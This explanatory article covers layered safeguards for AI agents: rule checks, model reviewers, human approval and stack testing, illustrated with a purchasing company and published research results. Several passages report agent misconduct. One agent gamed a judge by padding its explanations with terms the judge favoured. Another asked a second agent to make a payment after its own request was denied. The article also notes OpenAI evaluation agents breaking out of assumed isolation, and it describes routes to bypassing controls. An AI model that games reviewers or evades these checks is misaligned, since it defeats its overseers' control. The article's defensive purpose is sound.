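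Tests show that a reviewing model can give different verdicts on the same action. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's reviewer on three occasions, it missed 13, 10 and 16. Gomes and McPeak looked for cases where their reviewer was inconsistent, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four, which usually meant that its instructions were unclear. Clearer instructions helped, but nobody can write them for every case in advance.

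Model judges also make consistent errors, which another model can learn to exploit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven kinds of failure from months of running systems in which one model rewrites instructions and another scores the results. In one case, a judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. In another, the rewriting model changed an agent's instructions so that the agent filled its explanations with terms the judge favoured. The agent's pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but it was no better at finding defects.

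Wahi studied judges that assess contracts and code rather than approve actions, and some of the test sets were very small. The second failure still matters for auto mode and Auto-review, because an agent that receives a reason for each denial and tries again may learn what the reviewer accepts. The limits on repeated denials reduce this risk, and OpenAI says it watches for attempts to game the reviewer.

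Wahi revised the judge's scoring guide in four rounds, but this brought no lasting improvement in agreement with the reference scores either. Having the judge write an explanation before giving a score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. This result gives some support to auto mode's second check, which reasons before it decides.

Defenders of model reviewers reply that rules can't account for intent. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a role with full control of the account. Auto mode detected the mismatch. A rule against granting that role would also have stopped the agent, but it would have blocked the grant even when an administrator wanted it. Wahi accepts this point and considers model judges the only practical way to assess meaning at scale. The paper proposes that they advise while fixed checks make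 the final decision, so that a model's approval can't override a mechanical rejection.

Claude Code's "deny" rules already have this priority. Its "hard denies" are weaker. They cover actions the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but the reviewer still has to recognise those actions. Codex has a related problem. Its reviewer rates how risky an action is and how well the user authorised it. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, mostly on the grounds that they were small or reversible.

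The critics seem right about any limit that software can check exactly. If an agent may delete only Alex's files, and the storage system records who owns each file, an ordinary rule can enforce that limit without a miss rate of 8% or 20%. A second model is more useful where the limit depends on meaning, such as whether an email makes a promise.

### Where a person still decides

Both companies still leave some decisions to people. Anthropic tells users not to replace review of sensitive operations with auto mode, and its "ask" rules still prompt the user for approval. In organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, sessions start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use "deny" rules for the most dangerous commands and let the reviewer model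 judge the rest. One engineer returns to manual approval when the work affects other teams, such as when the agent comments on a colleague's code.

In Codex, the user reviews actions by default, and Auto-review is optional. The user must still give permission for each application that Codex operates on their computer. OpenAI says that in its own work Auto-review can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough, but other risky actions still stop.

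The purchasing company could divide its 60 undecided cases in a similar way. The ten payments would stay with the accountant. A model reviewer would check the 50 emails against a written rule that agents may confirm dates and quantities for existing orders but may not accept new prices or terms. If the model approved 40 emails and sent ten to the accountant, she would review 20 cases a day, which would take 100 minutes instead of five hours. The average wait would fall from about eight minutes to just over one.

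Whether this is safe depends on how often the reviewer misses a bad email, which nobody has measured for emails like these. Suppose one email a week accepts terms that the company would have refused. A reviewer that misses 17% of them would let one through about every six weeks, and one that misses 80% would do so in most weeks. The company should therefore first test the reviewer on its own past emails, including some that it knows were mistakes.

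## Combining the layers and testing the whole

The purchasing company now has rules, a detector, a model reviewer and an accountant, and their verdicts on a purchase will sometimes conflict. The company has to decide in advance which check runs first and which verdict overrides the others.

### Which verdict wins

The fastest and most certain checks should run first. A rule takes milliseconds, a model takes a second or more, and a person takes minutes. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) reports an average of 1.2 seconds per call to a model reviewer. At that speed, reviewing all of the fleet's 50,000 daily actions would take nearly 17 hours of model time, while reviewing 3% of them would take half an hour. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a security reason for limiting model review. Hostile text can mislead a model reviewer, so an attacker gets fewer chances if the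 reviewer reads fewer actions.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a similar division, with rules for explicit restrictions, a model for ambiguous cases and people for high-risk ones. The paper illustrates the framework with an email agent but doesn't test it.

The simplest way to settle a disagreement is to take the strictest verdict. Lupascu and Lupascu (2026), in *ElephantBroker*, describe software that manages an agent's memory and checks its actions. It puts every action into one of ten categories, such as financial or code change, and each category has a minimum level of oversight. The final verdict is

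*v* = max(*m*, *s*)

where *m* is that minimum and *s* is the result of the safety checks, both on a scale that runs from "allow" through "ask a person" to "deny".

In their example, a coding agent wants to release new software to customers. No safety check flags the release, but changes to the live system need approval, so the control software holds it until a technical lead agrees. During a code freeze, a rule blocks the release and no supervisor's approval can override it. The company can still change the rule, but only separately, when nobody is in a hurry to clear a request.

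Taking the strictest verdict stops more harmless actions, because every layer adds its own false alarms. If three checks each wrongly stop 1% of harmless actions, together they stop up to 3%, or about 1,500 of the fleet's actions a day. Some designs therefore let a more careful check clear a suspicion, as the second check in auto mode does, but never override a hard denial. In ClawSentry, a model reviewer can freely raise an action's risk level. It can lower the level only with a clearance specific to that action and its effect, and it cannot remove a hard rule's finding.

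The system also needs a rule for when a check gives no answer or an unreadable one. In *The Asimov Safety Architecture for Autonomous AI Agents*, Baysal (2026) applies default deny in both cases. This is one engineer's proposal for internet systems, not an adopted standard, and it has not been formally evaluated. Rules can also conflict, as when a contract requires the company to pay a supplier today but a spending freeze forbids it. Besanson wants designers to set the priorities in advance and send any remaining conflict to a person. If agents negotiated a solution among themselves, nobody could audit it properly afterwards.

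The riskiest verdict in a layered system is an early "allow", because it often ends the review. If a rule or a classifier wrongly allows a payment, the better-informed checks after it never run. That risk is acceptable for edits to draft orders. The fleet makes only 40 Fedwire payments a day, so the company can run every automatic check on each one and apply the strictest verdict.

### Three purchases

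Suppose an agent orders $420 of toner from an approved supplier. The order passes the rules on supplier, delivery address and amount. The agent checked the stock level first, as usual, so the detector raises no alert. Staff can cancel the order before dispatch, so the software places it at once and logs it. No model or person reviews it, although a later audit may include it.

Another agent requests a payment of $2,300 to an approved supplier, but the account number comes from an email and doesn't match the one on file. A rule denies the payment, so the request never reaches the model reviewer or the accountant. The agent then asks a second agent to make the payment.

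A system that judges each call separately would treat this as a new request. ClawSentry instead records what each denied action would have done and to what target, so it can recognise the same action when the agent tries a different tool or wording. When it is unclear whether two actions are equivalent, a more careful reviewer examines the new one. With a record like this, the purchasing company's software recognises the account number and blocks the second request. If the supplier really has changed banks, the payment will go through once accounts staff have updated the file.

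A third agent wants to buy six office chairs for $3,800. The supplier and the price are fine, but the order includes a maintenance plan that renews every year. No rule covers maintenance plans. The detector flags the order because the fleet has never bought one, and the model reviewer compares the order with the original request, which was to replace six broken chairs. The request doesn't show whether anyone wants the plan, so the reviewer passes the order to the accountant. She removes the plan, and the changed order goes through the rules again before the software places it.

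If the accountant keeps removing maintenance plans, the company should write a rule against recurring charges so she no longer has to look for them.

### Four complete designs

Several researchers have built or simulated complete stacks of these controls. Their designs differ most in who decides the cases that the early checks do not settle.

| Design | Who decides the hard cases | What the tests measured |
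|---|---|---|
| SARC, by Besanson | A person, within a deadline | Broken rules in simulated purchasing |
| ElephantBroker, by Lupascu and Lupascu | A supervisor with enough authority | Whether the software works as specified |
| ClawSentry, by Wang and colleagues | A model that can investigate, or a person if one is available | Successful attacks and completed tasks |
| Agent-Sentry, by Sequeira and Iqbal | A model | Attacks blocked and harmless runs allowed |

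None of these tests measured how well real people decided the hard cases, so the two designs that depend most on people have the least evidence about whether their final layer works.

Besanson's SARC combines its gate, monitor and auditor with a router that sends cases to people. Besanson simulated an agent placing 1,000 orders and repeated the simulation with 50 sets of random numbers. The agent's goal was to spend as much as possible, which gave it a reason to break the rules. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, first-time suppliers needed a review, and the agent had to slow down once its spending over 24 hours reached €475,000. The table shows averages per 1,000 orders.

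| Controls | Large orders without approval | Times over the spending limit | New suppliers without review | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 950 | 132 | 0 |
| Filter on the agent's text | 19.4 | 947 | 133 | 0 |
| Rule for large orders | 0 | 936 | 129 | 0 |
| General policy software | 0 | 937 | 0 | 134 |
| SARC | 0 | 99 | 0 | 160 |

The zeros follow from assuming that the software applies its rules perfectly and that no order can avoid them. Overspending is lower under SARC because SARC slows the agent down after it crosses the limit. No other set of controls in the simulation did this, and Besanson expects that policy software with the same response would do about as well.

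Besanson also tested rules that missed 10% of violations and enforcement that failed 5% of the time. An average of 3.7 large orders then went through without approval. Arithmetic gives nearly the same answer, since 26.8 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) is 3.9. The simulation therefore usefully illustrates why checks should come before an action, but it adds little evidence about how often real checks fail.

A more practical result is the number of cases SARC sent to people, which was 160 per 1,000. At that rate, the purchasing fleet's 580 daily orders would produce about 93 cases, which would take the accountant nearly eight hours to review. The simulation recorded whether a review took place, but not whether the reviewer made the right decision.

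ElephantBroker has more than 2,200 software tests, which check, for example, that a "block" verdict stops the tool from running. A company needs such tests, but they don't show how many harmful actions the rules would catch. Payments need particular care because the software saves time by storing its verdict on a tool call and reusing it when the same call comes again. A stored "allow" could let a second identical payment through after the first has used up the budget.

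Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry against malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that add abilities to an agent. ClawSentry reviews each package before the agent first uses it, then checks the agent's actions in three tiers. In one set of runs, rules checked 8,310 events, a model reviewed 1,036 of them, and the same model investigated 114 in more depth. On the SkillsSafety benchmark, attacks on five agents succeeded 33.5–49.7% of the time without ClawSentry and 9.1–15.0% with it. The attackers did not adapt to ClawSentry's rules, and attackers who did might succeed more often.

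Attacks succeeded more often in a smaller test when parts of ClawSentry were removed. The success rate was 12.7% (7 of 55 attacks) with every part in place, 19.3% (11 of 57) without the record of denied actions, and 23.7% (14 of 59) without the package review. With so few attacks, chance could explain much of the difference. The test never removed the model tiers, so it doesn't show how much they contribute.

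In another test of about 60 cases, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time when ClawSentry blocked the bad package and 24.6% when it only warned the agent. By the time the agent reads a warning, it may already have read the attacker's instructions.

ClawSentry had little effect on ordinary work, and agents with clean skills still completed 98.7% of their tasks. When the skill was malicious, agents completed 15 of 60 tasks with ClawSentry and 19 without it. They completed 26 with no skill, so the malicious skills reduced task completion more than ClawSentry did.

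Agent-Sentry learns from earlier runs. Its first layer is a classifier that examines the order of the calls and the source of each argument, such as the user's request or an outside email. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. For ambiguous actions, a second layer checks sensitive values, such as account numbers, against those in earlier legitimate runs, and a model judges any that remain undecided. On the researchers' own benchmark, the classifier settled 96.1% of decisions, the value check 0.8% and the model 3.1%.

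| Version | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Without the model, decided runs only | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Model alone, tuned instructions | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| Model alone, untuned instructions | 82.0% | 75.5% |

With well-tuned instructions, the model alone did about as well as the whole system. The other layers helped mainly by cutting the delay added to an average run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07, and by making the system less dependent on the wording of the model's instructions.

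Agent-Sentry did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Sequeira and Iqbal tested it on two existing benchmarks without retraining it, and it blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. On the same benchmarks, a version with hand-written patterns instead of the trained classifier blocked 95.0% of attacks and allowed 79.1% of harmless runs. A purchasing company that often adds new suppliers and tools might therefore prefer the simpler version, although it sent ten times as many decisions to the model on familiar tasks.

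Two other weaknesses matter for purchasing. Sequeira and Iqbal warn that the model won't reliably catch a fake invoice that differs from a real one only in the account number. The system also relies on the agent to report where each argument came from. Some checks compare these reports with the original text, but an agent under an attacker's influence could still mislead more than one layer with the same false report.

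### Why miss rates don't multiply

If a model reviewer misses 11.0% of dangerous actions and people miss 86.4%, the two together miss 9.5%, the product of those rates, only if people are as good at catching the actions the model misses as they are at catching the rest. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers provides a way to check this, because the testers and the model judged the same dangerous commands.

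| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The model missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those (5.2%), so adding this kind of human review cut the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. At their overall rate of 13.6%, the testers would have stopped about 16. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although with only six cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

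The correct calculation multiplies the model's miss rate by the share of *those misses* that people also miss. Here that is 116/1,053 × 110/116, or 10.4%.

The likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models. Multiplying the layers' miss rates causes only a small error in this experiment because the testers caught so little, but the error can be much larger when each layer is good. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful actions when a company tests them separately. Multiplication gives a combined miss rate of 0.1%. If the second and third layers each catch only half of the actions that get past the layers before them, the true rate is 2.5%, or 25 times as high.

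The testers and the model worked separately in this experiment. In a real stack, the accountant would know that the model had already checked a request, and might trust that check too much. She would also have far fewer requests to read, which might make her more careful.

Giving the layers different information is the best way to reduce the number of problems they all miss. For example, a rule can compare the account number on an invoice with the company's records, and a person can call the supplier on a number already on file. Neither check depends on how convincing the invoice looks. Baysal recommends using a different model for the reviewer than for the agent, which may help, but two models that read the same fake invoice can both accept it as real.

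### Testing the whole stack

A company should test the layers together before its agents handle real money, starting with a replay of recorded work. It runs a few weeks of past tool calls through the controls without carrying them out, then counts how many harmless actions the controls stop and how many cases they send to human reviewers. Sequeira and Iqbal tested Agent-Sentry this way because an agent behaves slightly differently each time it runs. With a fixed recording, any change in the results must come from the controls.

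A replay can't show what an agent does after a refusal, because the recording continues as if the refusal hadn't happened. So the company also needs live runs in a copy of its systems, with invented suppliers and no access to real bank accounts. These runs show whether agents recover from a refusal, give up or look for a way around it.

Next, the company plants harmful actions. These should include honest mistakes and overeager shortcuts as well as attacks, and some should unfold over several steps. During the test, every layer should judge every planted action, even if an earlier layer has already blocked it. Otherwise the company can't calculate how much the layers' misses overlap. The test should also include harmless actions that look suspicious, such as a genuine invoice from a new supplier.

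The number of planted actions limits what the test can show. If the stack catches all 60, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. Catching all 300 would lower that limit to about 1%.

The company needs new cases each time it changes the controls, because people tend to fix the exact examples they have seen. *HASTE* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. After each revision of an agent's controls, one model writes new attacks that the model making the revisions can't see in advance. Starting from only a description of an attack, the method cut the average success rate of attacks on four models from 51.4% to 35.8%. The share of tasks that agents completed both safely and usefully rose from 44.5% to 49.8%. More than a third of attacks still succeeded, so repeated testing of this kind improves weak controls but doesn't make them strong.

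The team then removes one layer at a time and reruns the same cases. If more attacks succeed without the detector, it was stopping attacks that the other layers miss. If nothing changes, the detector may be redundant, or the test may not include the problems it is meant to catch. The team should look at which cases changed as well as how many, since a layer that stops one large theft may be worth more than one that stops ten duplicate orders.

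The test should also include an absent reviewer. The team sends a payment for approval and lets the deadline pass. The payment must not go out, even if the accountant clicks "approve" an hour later. The team can then switch off the model reviewer, make it return nonsense, and disconnect the supplier database. In ClawSentry, if an optional model review fails, the verdict from the rules stands, but an action that requires a model review stays blocked until it gets one.

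Finally, the team checks that the agent cannot bypass the controls. It lists every credential, network connection and tool the agent can reach, then tries to make a payment without going through the gate. The team should try using a token from an old file, connecting directly to the bank, running a command that edits the rules, and sending a request to another agent with wider permissions. Besanson would prevent the last of these by limiting the second agent to the permissions both agents share. In July 2026, OpenAI's evaluation agents broke into another company's systems even though OpenAI had assumed the agents were isolated.

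Besanson also wrote a program that compares a system's log with its rules and reports any action that skipped a required check. It found no problems in the simulated runs. But an action that avoids the controls completely may leave no log entry, so the program would miss it. The purchasing company should therefore match the log against records that its agents can't affect, such as its bank statement. Every payment on the statement should have an approval in the log for the same amount and account number.

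### Signs of failure after launch

Some problems will appear only after the agents start real work. The table lists signs that a company can look for in its logs and outside records.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A payment on the bank statement has no approval in the log | A path avoids the gate | Stray credentials and tools with their own bank access |
| The software refuses an action, then allows one with the same effect | The rule covers only one tool or form of words | Whether the system remembers denied effects |
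| Refusals jump after the company adds a tool | The detector or list of known values is out of date | Recent refusals that involve the new tool |
| Legitimate orders fail mostly at lunchtime | Requests expire while the reviewer is away | The number of timeouts by hour |
| Two layers miss the same planted actions | Both rely on the same information | Whether either one consults an independent record |
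| The stack does well in tests but misses real incidents | The team tuned it on its own test cases | Results on new cases that the team has not seen |
| A layer stops nothing for weeks | It has lost its connection, or earlier layers catch everything | A planted action that only this layer should catch |

A layer that stops nothing is easy to overlook because it causes no complaints. For example, if the purchasing company renames its payment tool, a prohibition that still refers to the old name will stop matching, and payments will go through unchecked. The company should therefore test each layer every day with a harmless case that the layer is supposed to catch, and treat a miss as an outage.
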